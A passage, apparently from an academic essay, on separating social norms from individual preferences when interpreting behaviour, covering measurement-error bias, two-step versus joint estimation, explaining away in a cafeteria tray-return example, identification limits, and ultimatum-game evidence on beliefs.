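If the proper act tends to cost money, as in the dictator game, the correlation is negative and the payoff's coefficient is biased downwards. With a correlation of −0.6, the coefficient would be 0.22. If people in the first example cared nothing about payoff, the regression would still give it a coefficient of 0.08, so noise in the ratings can make people appear to have a preference that none of them has. Carpenter and Robbett's finding that some concern for a worse-off partner remains once the norm is in the model is open to this objection, though with about 100 raters per condition the bias should be small.

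Collecting more choices only narrows the interval around the wrong value, whereas collecting more ratings of each act reduces the error in the measured norm. With ten times as many raters, the error variance in the example falls to 0.025 and the estimated coefficients are 0.48 and 0.31. The Murphy–Topel formula assumes that the first-stage error shrinks toward zero in this way as the data grow, which doesn't happen if the researcher keeps adding acts but has only a few people rate each one.

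Real rating errors are also more complicated than the ones in this example. James Bland describes a similar problem in *Using your structural estimates as explanatory variables in regression models*, a chapter on experimental economics. Many researchers measure attitudes to risk with a list of choices between lotteries, then use the result to explain some other behaviour. Where a person switches from the safer to the riskier lottery shows only that their risk aversion lies within a range, but researchers commonly enter the midpoint, or the number of safe choices, as though it were exact. Appropriateness labels are imprecise in the same way. "Somewhat appropriate" covers a range of views, and a rater who errs about an act at the top of the scale can err only downwards. So 0.36 and 0.38 show the direction and rough size of the bias, but they do not provide a way to correct it.

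Bland's remedy is to estimate the measurement and the behaviour together, leaving each person's risk aversion uncertain within its range. Using data from an experiment on competitiveness, Bland estimates that women are about 45 percentage points less likely to choose to enter a tournament than men with the same risk preferences, with a 95% interval of 26 to 62. The chapter gives no matching estimate from the cruder control, so it doesn't show how much the remedy changed the result.

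### Replacing the rating with a better guess

There is a cheaper way to reduce the bias. A very high rating is more likely than not to be partly a lucky error, so the best guess at the true norm is somewhat closer to the average. With a reliability of 0.8, the best guess from the rating alone is 0.8X. Using it in place of X raises the norm's coefficient from 0.36 to 0.45, but the payoff's stays at 0.38, because rescaling a variable does nothing for its neighbours. The guess has to take the payoff into account as well:

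E[φ | X, p] = 0.6p + 0.72(X − 0.6p)

A regression on this quantity and on p gives exactly 0.50 and 0.30. Kuha and Bakk likewise argue that attitude scores must depend on the other explanatory variables in the model. They also explain that the method soon becomes impractical because each new equation needs its own set of scores. A single table of norm ratings therefore can't serve all the equations.

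Kuha and Bakk's two-step method fixes only the parameters that link attitudes to answers, then averages over all the values that each person's attitude might have. Their simulations compare this with the common shortcut of giving each person a score and treating it as an observation. With 1,000 people and a true slope of 0.632 between two attitudes, the two-step estimates were off by less than 0.01 on average, while the shortcut's were too low by 0.11 to 0.32. In the worst setting, the shortcut halved the slope, and its 95% intervals contained the true slope in 20% of datasets with 200 people and in fewer than 2% with 1,000.

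The shortcut did as well as the two-step method when the explanatory attitude was the only unobserved quantity and the only explanatory variable. The scores were already best guesses of the 0.8X kind, and there was no other explanatory variable whose estimate the error could bias. A researcher who relates behaviour only to a norm may therefore do well enough with scores. But a model used to infer preferences nearly always includes a second motive, the preference itself, because that is what the researcher wants to estimate.

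### When plug-in does no harm

Treating the norm as known is safe if the ratings greatly outnumber the choices. With ten ratings for every meal in the cafeteria, the nominal 95% interval covers the truth 94% of the time. In a real example, Kuha and Bakk compared attitudes to work in 36 European countries. They estimated the link between attitudes and answers from nearly 59,000 people together, then ran the second step on the 1,000 to 2,000 people in each country. The first step contributed almost nothing to the standard errors. Pooling on that scale assumes that the questions work identically in every country, and pooling norm ratings would also assume that everyone shares the norm.

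A researcher can also use an uncorrected test, one that ignores error in the ratings, to reject the hypothesis that the norm has no effect. If the norm's true weight is zero, errors in the ratings don't affect predicted behaviour, so they neither bias the other coefficients nor add to the uncertainty. In Kuha and Bakk's simulations with no relationship between the attitudes, intervals that ignored uncertainty from the first step still contained the true value about 95% of the time. This argument does not justify skipping the correction when estimating the size of the effect or testing whether people have a preference apart from the norm.

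Kuha and Bakk note that a researcher may choose to regard the first step as a definition, in which case its sampling error is irrelevant. Someone who asks how well the average of these 25 ratings predicts behaviour, or how far diners comply with the cafeteria's posted rules, doesn't need to allow for uncertainty about the norm. But a claim about what the diner wants, given what people there really expect, does need that allowance.

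### One step or two?

An alternative is to estimate all the parameters together, choosing the values that make the whole dataset as probable as possible. Kuha and Bakk compared these one-step estimates with their two-step estimates. In theory, the variances of the two differ only in the uncertainty about the first-step parameters. One-step estimation gains to the extent that the rest of the data contain information about those parameters, and Kuha and Bakk expect them to contain little. In the cafeteria with flat priors it gains nothing, because the meals provide information only about the sum of norm and preference, and the joint estimate has the same standard error of 0.206.

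In Kuha and Bakk's simulations with 1,000 people, the two methods had almost identical typical errors. For example, the error was 0.118 for the two-step method and 0.112 for the one-step method when the relationship was strong and the questions were weak. With 200 people and the least informative questions, the two-step method occasionally produced an estimate that was far off, which raised its typical error to 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the one-step method. In models with three attitudes, the one-step method did worse because the software sometimes failed to find the best-fitting values. When Kuha and Bakk deliberately misspecified which questions measured which attitude, both methods were biased. The two-step estimates were noticeably less biased, but still too biased for the method to be a reliable safeguard against this kind of error.

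Kuha and Bakk's survey data show a difference that accuracy figures do not capture. The data come from the European Values Study, which asked people which aspects of a job they thought important. Kuha and Bakk used three answers (good pay, good hours, generous holidays) to measure extrinsic work values and three others (initiative, achievement, responsibility) to measure intrinsic ones. They estimated the gap between men and women in these values three times for 1,374 people in the Netherlands, each time controlling for more background characteristics.

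| Estimates for intrinsic values, Netherlands | Gender only | Plus age and household | Plus education, class and work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of "a responsible job", two steps | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Weight of "a responsible job", one step | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Men minus women, two steps | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Men minus women, one step | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Men minus women, scores treated as observed | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

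Kuha and Bakk set the weight of the "initiative" answer at one, and the other weights are relative to it. The one-step and two-step methods agree closely on the gap between men and women, and the shortcut with scores understates it, as in the simulations. But under one-step estimation, the meaning of "intrinsic values" shifts with the choice of controls. The weight on caring about a responsible job is over a third larger in the last column than in the first, though the answers are the same. Kuha and Bakk use an older term for this, "interpretational confounding", which means that variables that should be separate from a concept end up helping to define it.

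The shift was mild for attitudes that vary by degrees, but it can be drastic when the hidden variable is a category. In earlier work on such models, Kuha and Bakk found that changing the control variables switched the estimated categories between two quite different configurations, so comparing the one-step results made little sense. A norm that either exists or doesn't is also a hidden category. If a researcher estimates it together with the preferences, adding a motive to the preference model could change which situations appear to have a norm.

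## Inferring the norm and the preferences together

One-step estimation picks a single norm and a single preference, whereas the joint posterior assigns a probability to every combination of the two. In the cafeteria example, one returned tray raised the probability that the diner wanted to return it from 0.30 to 0.51, and the probability of a norm from 0.50 to 0.72. Both rose because either would help explain why the diner returned the tray. They are also rival explanations, so anything else the visitor learns about the norm will change the estimate of the diner's preference.

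### How a norm explains away a wish

If a local now tells the visitor that people here expect one another to return their trays, the probability of the wish falls from 0.51 to 0.37. If the local says that nobody minds either way, it rises to 0.89. Learning about the diner's preference likewise changes the probability of a norm. If the diner mentions loving a tidy table, that probability falls from 0.72 to 0.51, almost back to where it began. If the diner admits to not caring about trays at all, it rises to 0.93.

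Before the diner acted, learning about the norm would not have changed the visitor's probability of 0.30 for the wish, because the visitor assumed that the norm and the wish were independent. They become dependent only once the visitor has a returned tray to explain. This is usually called explaining away. Druzdzel (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, describes it as the most common way of reasoning from one cause of an observed event to another, but adds that evidence for one cause can also make another more likely.

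Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, worked out exactly when each happens. If the two causes are independent beforehand, a norm lowers the inferred wish when

P(return | both) × P(return | neither) < P(return | wish only) × P(return | norm only)

It raises the inferred wish when the left side is larger and makes no difference when the two sides are equal. In the cafeteria, the left side is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and the right side is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63.

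The condition follows from Bayes' rule. A return multiplies the odds of the wish by the probability of a return with the wish divided by the probability of a return without it. This factor is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, where there is a norm, and 0.90/0.05, or 18, where there is none. The norm weakens the evidence because it makes the factor smaller, and cross-multiplying that inequality gives the condition above.

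A norm can also strengthen the evidence that a return gives for a preference. Suppose the return station is up two flights of stairs, so that hardly anyone bothers unless they want to return the tray and also feel that others expect it. Let the chance of a return be 0.05 with neither cause, 0.10 with either one alone and 0.90 with both. The left side is now 0.045 and the right side 0.01. After a return, the probability of the wish is 0.46 if there is no norm and 0.79 if there is one.

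Explaining away can also work through a chain of causes. Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house and may have either a cold or an allergy to cats. He notices small paw prints on the furniture, which suggest a cat and make a cold less likely. Then he hears a small dog bark next door. The dog accounts for the prints, so a cat becomes less likely and a cold more likely again. With Henrion and Druzdzel's probabilities, the chance of a cold is 0.52 after the sneeze, about 0.27 after the prints and about 0.44 after the bark. Most participants got the directions of these changes right without using numbers.

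Many of those participants reasoned by comparing a few complete stories, such as "a cold, no cat, and the dog made the prints". This works well when the neglected stories are improbable, as a simultaneous cold and allergy would be for Harry, but it works badly in the cafeteria. A visitor who compared only "wants to, no norm" with "norm, doesn't want to" would put the probability that the diner wants to return the tray at 0.36 instead of 0.51. That comparison leaves out the story with both the wish and the norm, which has a probability of 0.26 once the diner has returned the tray.

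### An average of the fixed-norm estimates

The joint estimate of the wish, 0.51, is an average of the two fixed-norm estimates, with a weight of 0.28 on 0.89 and 0.72 on 0.37. With any number of possible norms, the joint estimate is still a weighted average, and each norm's weight is its probability given all the data, p(φ | X, Y). A norm that explains the behaviour well therefore counts for more. The joint estimate always lies within the range of the fixed-norm estimates, so if all the plausible norms lead to roughly the same preference, their weights matter little.

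Here Y includes everyone's behaviour. Because a norm applies to all the diners, other people's trays help to set the weights for this one.

### What the other diners reveal

Suppose the visitor has also watched ten other diners, each of whom has the same 0.3 chance of wanting to return a tray. Each diner returns the tray with probability 0.775 if there is a norm and 0.305 if there isn't. Every returned tray therefore multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.775/0.305, or 2.54, and every abandoned tray multiplies them by 0.225/0.695, or 0.32.

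If nine of the ten return their trays, the odds of a norm rise from even to about 1,430 to 1, and this diner's own return raises them to about 3,600 to 1. The estimate that assumes a norm then gets nearly all the weight, and the probability of the wish is 0.37. If only three of the ten return theirs, the odds are about 64 to 1 against a norm even after this diner's return, and the probability of the wish is 0.88.

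| Others who return their trays, out of 10 | Probability of a norm | Probability that this diner wants to return the tray |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 9 | over 0.99 | 0.37 |

This diner does the same thing in every row. The estimate changes most in the middle of the table, where it falls from 0.83 to 0.43 when two more of the ten strangers return their trays. A visitor who used the cut posterior, which estimates the norm without using any behaviour, would answer 0.63 in every row.

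People treat common behaviour as a sign of convention. Zhao, Baron and Hamlin (2016), in *Using Behavioral Consensus to Learn about Social Conventions in Early Childhood*, note that adults judge whether an act is conventional by how many people do it, and found that children become more sensitive to this cue between two and five years old. Common behaviour can also reflect a common taste, but nine returned trays are such strong evidence of a norm here because the visitor is sure that only about three diners in ten want to return them.

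A single reprimand can be as informative about the norm as seeing what several diners do with their trays. Suppose the visitor has seen just one other diner, who left a tray on the table. That lowers the probability of a norm from 0.50 to 0.24. If the diner whose wish is being inferred then returns a tray, the probability of the wish is 0.65. Now suppose that before the tray is returned, a bystander scolds the diner who left one, and that such a scolding is ten times as likely where there is a norm. The probability of a norm rises to 0.76, and the returned tray then puts the probability of the wish at only 0.42. If the visitor later learns that the bystander scolds everyone about everything, the reprimand no longer counts as evidence of a norm, and the probability of the wish goes back to 0.65.

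### When the norm shapes the wish

So far, diners have been equally likely to want to return a tray whether or not there is a norm. In practice, people who grow up with a norm often come to like what it requires. Suppose that half of diners want to return their trays where there is a norm, but only one in ten where there is none. The overall share is still 0.3. After a return, the probability that the diner wanted to return the tray is 0.67 without a norm and 0.58 with one, compared with 0.89 and 0.37 under independence. The norm still makes a return weaker evidence that the diner wanted to do it, but it also makes diners more likely to want to in the first place, and the two effects nearly cancel.

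With shares of 55% and 5%, the effect reverses, and the estimates become 0.49 without a norm and 0.62 with one. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, describe the same reversal for two kinds of mosquito that carry a disease. If both kinds rarely bite but almost always bite together, a patient who learns of one bite should become more confident of the other, even though either bite alone would explain the fever. Whether a norm counts against a preference therefore depends on how the two are correlated in a population, and the observer has to include some assumption about that correlation in the model.

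### Do people reason this way?

Tan and Ong asked 200 Americans about the characters in two situations. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant that has a tray-return station and leaves the tray behind, while Casey looks on and can either object or stay silent. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches. For each situation, Tan and Ong divided the participants into five groups. Four groups estimated the models' inputs, such as how likely the norm was to exist, how likely Bailey was to want to return the tray, and how likely Bailey was to return it depending on whether the norm existed and whether Bailey wanted to return it. The fifth group, of about 50 people, judged the norm and the desires after learning what the characters had done. Tan and Ong could then set up each model with the first four groups' estimates and compare its predictions with the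 fifth group's judgments.

They compared three complete models. In the fully connected model, norms influence both desires and actions. In the joint-effect model, norms and desires both influence actions but are independent of each other. In the desire-mediation model, norms affect actions only by changing what people want. They also tested two reduced models, one without norms and one without desires. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with the fifth group's average judgments.

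| Model | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The participants' reasoning followed the general pattern of joint inference. They thought the norm less likely after Bailey left the tray, and more likely again after Casey objected. But the tray results make it hard to tell which model people have in mind. The model without norms did exactly as well as the fully connected one. The two models that did best were the joint-effect model and desire mediation, but other participants had rejected an assumption of each. They judged that desires do depend on the norm, contrary to the joint-effect model, and that a norm makes a return more likely even when the person's desire stays the same, contrary to desire mediation.

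Tan and Ong suspect that participants differed too much from one another for the averages to distinguish the models. Before anyone had acted, many participants were also already certain that the tray norm existed, so a returned tray could hardly make them more certain. Each correlation is also based on only a handful of average judgments, and a model's predictions can correlate well with those while being consistently too high or too low.

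The littering situation distinguishes the models better because the norm there opposes the desire. If norms affect actions only through desires, an observer can attribute the dropped paper entirely to Avery's wish to drop it and keep believing in the norm. Participants' belief in the norm fell by more than this desire-mediation model predicted, and the fully connected model came closest to their judgments. Averaged over the two situations, though, the fully connected model scores only slightly higher than the joint-effect model (0.939 against 0.931). Tan and Ong conclude that accurate predictions require both norms and desires. The littering results support that conclusion, but the desires-only result for trays does not.

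### Relationships as a cost of acting

Chen and colleagues ran six experiments with 1,554 Americans to test their model, in which people's relationship can make a joint act uncomfortable. In two of the experiments, observers read the burrito stories knowing the characters' relationship and inferred how much they wanted the food. In two others, observers learned how much the characters wanted the food and inferred how close the characters were. The last two replaced food with other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a sleeping bag or confiding the details of a breakup.

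These reversed experiments also show explaining away. Observers who saw two people bite from the same burrito inferred that the pair was close, but less strongly if both were very hungry or the nearest knife was a long walk away, because either fact already accounted for the bite. When observers didn't know where the knives were, they inferred from a shared bite both that the pair was close and that knives were hard to get, much as one returned tray raises the probability of both the norm and the wish.

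Chen and colleagues compared their full model with two reduced versions. One includes desire and physical effort but not discomfort. The other includes only discomfort, so it treats a risky act as a direct sign of closeness. The last two columns of the table give the full model's advantage over each, in log-likelihood per participant on stories held back from model fitting. An advantage of 0.11 means the full model made a typical participant's answers about 12% more probable, and an advantage of 4.33 means it made them about 76 times as probable. The figures are for the version of the model that Chen and colleagues specified before collecting the data.

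| Experiment | Observers knew | Observers inferred | People | Advantage over no discomfort | Advantage over discomfort only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, food | Relationship, effort | Desire | 481 | 0.11 | 3.30 |
| 1b, food | Relationship | Desire, effort | 237 | −0.03 | 5.30 |
| 2a, food | Desire, effort | Relationship | 239 | 4.33 | 0.08 |
| 2b, food | Desire | Relationship, effort | 120 | 2.55 | 3.06 |
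| 3a, other | Relationship | Desire, effort | 239 | −0.03 | 4.06 |
| 3b, other | Desire | Relationship, effort | 238 | 2.12 | 1.92 |

When observers inferred the relationship, a model without discomfort failed because it does not represent relationships. When they inferred desire, including discomfort helped much less. It helped slightly if observers knew how much effort the safer option would take. If they also had to infer the effort, the full model did no better than the one without discomfort. The confidence intervals for both differences include zero.

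After examining the model's errors, Chen and colleagues changed it so that surprising acts make observers attend more to the alternatives relevant to the question. With this change, the full model outperformed the one without discomfort by 0.34 in experiment 1b and 0.15 in experiment 3a, and neither interval includes zero. Since they made the change after seeing the data, it needs testing on new data.

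Chen and colleagues had planned to use log-likelihood as their main measure but switched to correlation, on which the full model looks much better. Its predictions correlated at 0.987 with the average judgments in the second pair of experiments and at 0.988 in the third. They argue that log-likelihood misses the pattern of interest, the shift in judgments from one relationship to another, which a model without discomfort cannot reproduce. Both measures are informative, because the correlations describe averages over many people and stories, while individual answers varied a lot. The act and the facts that Chen and colleagues varied about the relationship or desire explained between 21% and 48% of the variation in individual answers, depending on the question.

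In all six experiments, observers knew either the desire or the relationship, so they never had to infer both together. Sometimes they had to infer physical effort along with whichever they didn't know. The experiments therefore show that people adjust for a social context they know and can infer one they don't. Tan and Ong's study comes closer to the visitor's problem, in which both the norm and the wish are uncertain.

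### Reasoning well and being right

Bailey and Avery are as fictional as the burrito eaters, so Tan and Ong's study cannot show whether people's conclusions are accurate either.

Other experiments suggest that people depart from the joint answer in a consistent direction. Cruz and colleagues report that people explain away less than the causal structure of a problem implies, and *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists failures to explain away among the known errors in causal judgment, along with a tendency to draw conclusions that are too cautious. An observer who explains away too little would hear the bystander scold someone and still overestimate how much the next diner wanted to return the tray. Cruz and colleagues think this may happen partly because people assume that causes reinforce one another, in which case weaker explaining away could be correct.

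Psychologists have long argued that people make a similar mistake, called the correspondence bias or fundamental attribution error, in which observers attribute too much to a person's character even when the situation constrained what the person did. *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'* argues that researchers have seen an error here only because they used the wrong benchmark, one in which situations and dispositions determine behaviour completely. In the cafeteria example, if the norm made every diner return the tray, a return would reveal nothing about the diner, and the probability of the wish should stay at 0.30. But 30% of diners without the wish ignore the norm, compared with 5% of those with it, so a visitor who knows about the norm is still right to raise the estimate to 0.37 after seeing a return.

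### What joint inference gains

If the whole model is right, no other use of the same data does better on average than the joint posterior. Jacob and colleagues, citing a 1988 paper by Zellner, describe it as the optimal way to learn about all the unknowns in that case. How much it helps varies from case to case. Suppose the visitor tours many cafeterias where the assumptions of the example hold, watches one diner in each and states a probability that this diner wants to return the tray. We score each answer by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the diner has the wish and 0 if not. The average scores are as follows, and lower is better.

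| How the visitor treats the norm | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Joint posterior | 0.156 |
| Cut posterior | 0.163 |
| Always assumes a norm | 0.168 |
| Ignores the behaviour and always answers 0.30 | 0.210 |
| Always assumes there is no norm | 0.231 |

A visitor who always assumes that there is no norm does worse than one who ignores behaviour, because the first visitor infers from the returned trays wishes that many diners don't have. The joint posterior does only slightly better than the cut, since one tray provides little evidence about the norm. If the visitor watched enough other diners in each cafeteria to settle whether it had a norm, the joint score would improve to about 0.127, while the other scores would stay the same.

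The joint posterior also captures how the two uncertainties are related. After seeing one returned tray, the visitor is unsure about the norm (0.72) and the wish (0.51), but almost certain that at least one of them is present. The probability that both are absent is only 0.03, whereas treating the two as independent would give 0.14. If the visitor later learns that there was no norm, they can use the joint posterior to update the probability of the wish to 0.89 without going back to the original observation.

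On the continuous scale, joint inference is more precise because it uses behaviour as extra measurements of the norm. With ratings from 25 locals and 400 of one diner's meals, the standard error on that diner's preference was about 0.2, nearly all of it due to uncertainty about the norm. Suppose the visitor also observes 100 other diners at 25 meals each, and knows that preferences vary between diners with a standard deviation of one and average zero, so that people who like returning trays balance those who dislike it. Each of these diners' average behaviour then measures the norm with a variance of 1 + 1/25, or 1.04, so it is almost as informative as another local's rating. Together, the 100 diners provide about as much information as 96 extra raters. The standard error on the first diner's preference falls to about 0.10 without the visitor surveying anyone else.

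Jacob and colleagues point out that joint inference also predicts behaviour better than plug-in estimation when there are plenty of behaviour data, because it can adjust both the norm and the preference to fit those data. In the linear cafeteria model, this adjustment makes no difference to predictions for the same diner in the same place, because the plug-in errors in the norm and the preference cancel out.

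The saving of 96 raters depends on knowing that preferences average zero. If the visitor has no idea what diners like on average, watching the other 100 diners reveals only the sum of the norm and that average, so the standard error stays at about 0.2 however many of them the visitor watches.

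## When behaviour alone cannot separate a norm from a preference

In the linear cafeteria model, the average of one diner's acts settles at θ + φ, the sum of the diner's preference and the norm. If it settles at 2, there may be no norm and a preference of 2, or a norm of 3 and a preference of −1. Adding any constant to φ and subtracting it from θ leaves the probability of every act unchanged, so the visitor cannot separate the two by watching for longer. Koşar and O'Dea explain in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (2022) that parameters are identified if different values would produce different distributions of the data. By that definition, the diner's acts identify the sum but not θ and φ separately.

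The difference matters once the norm changes. In a place where nobody expects diners to return their trays, this diner will take 2 units of trouble if the sum was all preference, and none if it was all norm.

Suppose the visitor has no ratings of the norm, gives the preference θ and the norm φ independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and learns from unlimited meals that θ + φ = 2. Plug-in estimation requires a value for the norm, and a visitor who sets it to 0 will conclude that the preference is exactly 2. Joint estimation gives the preference a mean of 1, because the most probable pair adding up to 2 is 1 and 1. Its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.82 after one meal and 0.72 after ten, and approaches 0.71 as meals accumulate. The cut posterior leaves the norm at its prior, so θ = 2 − φ has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.

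The next table shows how the estimated preference changes if the visitor is more or less sure beforehand that the norm is close to 0. Each entry gives the estimate, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Prior standard deviation of the norm | Plug-in, norm set to 0 | Joint | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 (0) | 1.6 (0.45) | 2.0 (0.5) |
| 1 | 2.0 (0) | 1.0 (0.71) | 2.0 (1) |
| 2 | 2.0 (0) | 0.4 (0.89) | 2.0 (2) |

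The diner behaves the same way in all three rows. Joint estimation divides the sum in proportion to the two prior variances, so its answer depends on the priors, just as the plug-in answer depends on the assumed norm. The cut estimate stays at 2 only because the prior for the norm is centred on 0. If it were centred on 1, the cut estimate would be 1 and the joint estimate, with both prior standard deviations equal to 1, would be 0.5. With flat priors on both the norm and the preference, every preference would remain equally plausible.

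The joint posterior at least stays wide, unlike the plug-in posterior. But a researcher cannot tell from its mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.71 that more data would leave it unchanged. The researcher can find out by refitting the model with different priors, or by checking whether the posterior keeps narrowing as the data accumulate.

### What it takes to separate them

Ratings of the norm are the most direct remedy. If 25 locals give ratings that average 0.5, the plug-in estimate of the preference is 1.50, the joint estimate 1.46 and the cut estimate 1.52. The joint and cut standard deviations are both about 0.2. The three methods now nearly agree, though all still assume that one unit of rating moves behaviour by one unit.

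Survey answers can also be more informative when the same people's real choices are observed. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) considers surveys that ask people how likely they would be to choose an option in a hypothetical situation. If the data include the same people's real choices, the answers can identify how people would choose on average in each real situation, even if hypothetical answers are biased. If the answers and choices come from separate data sets, the researcher generally gets only a range of possible values for that average.

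Another remedy is to observe the same diner in several places. If the diner's average act is 2 in one cafeteria and 0.5 in another, the norm is 1.5 units stronger in the first, provided the preference is the same in both. But the level of the norms is still unknown. Even observing each of ten diners in all ten cafeterias, which gives 100 averages for 20 unknowns, would not determine it, because raising every norm by one and lowering every preference by one would fit the data equally well.

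A similar result holds for people who plan ahead. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that two sufficiently different environments identify a person's rewards up to a constant. Adding a constant to every reward does not change any decision in their setting, but in the cafeteria the missing constant determines how much trouble the diner would take if there were no norm.

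Combining data from several places with ratings is more useful than using either alone, because it shows how strongly behaviour depends on the rating. If locals rate the two norms at 1.2 and 0.2, the diner's behaviour changes by 1.5 for a one-unit change in rating. The preference is then 2 − 1.5 × 1.2, or 0.2. This assumes that a rating of zero means no pressure, which a survey scale does not guarantee.

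Observing the diner in a place without any norm would settle the level. If the diner takes 1.2 units of trouble there, the preference is 1.2 and the norm in the original cafeteria is 0.8. Such a place is hard to find. People who have followed a norm for years may obey it out of habit where nobody expects them to, and the visitor would count that habit as a preference. Anonymity is not enough to remove a norm either, since Krupka and Weber's raters strongly disapproved of keeping all the money even when the other person was an anonymous stranger.

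The visitor could also compare meals with and without enforcement. Suppose a member of staff watches the return station at some meals, and the diner takes 2 units of trouble when watched and 1.4 when not. Being watched then accounts for 0.6. The remaining 1.4 includes the preference and whatever part of the norm the diner obeys unwatched, so it is an upper limit on the preference if the norm never discourages returns. For the comparison to be fair, staff must choose which meals to watch at random. If they watch mainly when they expect trays to be left, the comparison will understate the effect of enforcement.

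### Asking people what they expect

Economists have a similar problem with expectations. A worker who saves a lot may be patient, or may expect only a small pension. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Koşar and O'Dea describe the alternative of surveying people about their beliefs. Respondents to the US Health and Retirement Study, for example, report how much they expect to receive in Social Security payments. With these answers, a researcher can estimate patience under less restrictive assumptions.

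Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, tested how much difference this makes. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A generous offer may reflect a dislike of unequal shares or a fear of refusal. Here θ is the proposer's preference, and φ corresponds to the refusals the proposer expects.

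Bellemare and colleagues drew their players from a representative Dutch internet panel. Each of 377 proposers divided 1,000 points, worth €10, by choosing one of eight offers that did not include an even split. The proposers then estimated how many people in 100 would accept each possible offer. Another 335 people said which offers they would accept. The model gives a player the utility

v = own payoff − α·(amount behind) − β·(amount ahead)

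with squared terms to let the dislike of inequality grow faster or slower than the gap. A proposer compares the offers by Q·v, where Q is the probability of acceptance that the proposer has in mind, and chooses with some random error.

Bellemare and colleagues estimated one version of the model with proposers' reported beliefs and another with rational expectations, which sets Q to the actual acceptance rate for everyone. They then used each version to predict how a separate group of panel members had played a dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. They had not used this group's choices in the estimation.

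In the dictator game, 7.3% of people gave nothing. The version with reported beliefs predicted 6.9%, and the version with rational expectations predicted 67.1%. The reported-beliefs version was less accurate for gifts close to an even split, predicting that 44% would give 450 points and 31% would give 550, when the actual figures were 51% and 25%. The rational-expectations version predicted almost no gifts of 450.

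The acceptance rates may explain why the two versions disagree so much. The table compares the actual rates with the model's estimate of the rates a reference group of proposers expected. (Bellemare and colleagues found no significant differences in beliefs by age, sex, education, income or work.) The last two columns show the points a purely selfish proposer would expect to earn.

| Offer | Actually accepted | Believed | Expected points, actual rate | Expected points, believed rate |
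|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 16% | 31% | 132 | 264 |
| 300 | 32% | 42% | 222 | 293 |
| 450 | 93% | 54% | 513 | 299 |
| 550 | 92% | 59% | 412 | 265 |

At the actual rates, a selfish proposer should offer 450, since offering 300 would earn 291 fewer points on average. A researcher who assumes that proposers know these rates can therefore explain most of the generous offers as self-interest. At the rates that proposers believed, a selfish proposer has almost no reason to prefer 450 to 300. Yet 92% of proposers offered 450 or 550, so a dislike of inequality explains more of their generosity in the version with reported beliefs.

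Assuming rational expectations is a form of plug-in estimation. Here the plugged-in values measured responders' behaviour well, but the inferred preferences were still wrong because proposers acted on their own beliefs. The same could happen with norms if a researcher measures the norm accurately but the diner has misjudged it.

Reported beliefs can also be biased. Half the proposers estimated how many people would accept each offer, and the other half estimated how many would refuse. For an offer of 150, the wording shifted the estimated belief by about 14 percentage points in each direction, compared with about 3 for offers near an even split. Bellemare and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that the two wordings caused equal and opposite errors. They also asked about beliefs only after proposers had made their offers, and did not pay for accuracy, so some proposers may have reported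 beliefs that justified their offers.

Proposers who dislike being behind might also be unusually optimistic or pessimistic about acceptance. If so, treating beliefs as independent of preferences would bias the preference estimates. Bellemare and colleagues therefore estimated the two together and allowed them to be correlated. They describe the correlation between optimism and dislike of being behind as negative, but their table of estimates appears to list it as 0.92, so its direction is unclear.

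The estimates imply that people can make similar offers for different reasons. In simulations of men without jobs, every group made mostly near-even offers in the ultimatum game. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, the young and highly educated men gave much less, so their near-even offers in the ultimatum game seem to have been largely strategic. The older and less educated men remained generous in both games.

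Responders' motives are ambiguous too, since someone who refuses a low offer may dislike the unequal shares or resent the proposer's intentions. In *Preferences, Intentions, and Expectations*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2007) separated the two motives by asking responders how likely they thought each offer was. The relative importance of the motives varied with responders' social and economic background.

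### Estimating the preferences first

Researchers can also reverse Krupka and Weber's order by first measuring preferences where beliefs about other people don't matter, then using those preferences to infer beliefs elsewhere. *Preference Based Subjective Beliefs* (2018) applies this approach to 288 students at the University of Alicante.

For 24 rounds, each student chose among four ways of dividing money with a partner, and a random draw decided whose choice counted. Students didn't have to guess what their partner would do, so these choices could be used to estimate preferences alone. In the estimates pooled across students, being one unit behind the partner was as bad as losing 0.30 units of one's own money, and being one unit ahead was as bad as losing 0.72. The individual data for about half the students were also consistent with pure selfishness.

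In the next 24 rounds, the chosen division became a contract for joint work. Each partner decided whether to make an effort, which cost 10. If both made the effort, each received the full payment in the contract. If only one did, each received a quarter of it, and if neither did, they received nothing.

Suppose the contract pays each partner 20. A selfish student gains 10 if both partners work, gains 5 if only the other partner works, and loses 5 if only the student works. The student should therefore work if the chance that the partner will work is above 0.50. A student with the pooled preferences also dislikes the gap of 10 between the partners when only one of them works. This dislike lowers the student's payoff by 7.2 when only the partner works and by 3 when only the student works, so the threshold falls to about 0.40. A researcher who sees a student work can conclude that the student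 put the chance above 0.50 if the student is selfish, or above about 0.40 if the student has the pooled preferences.

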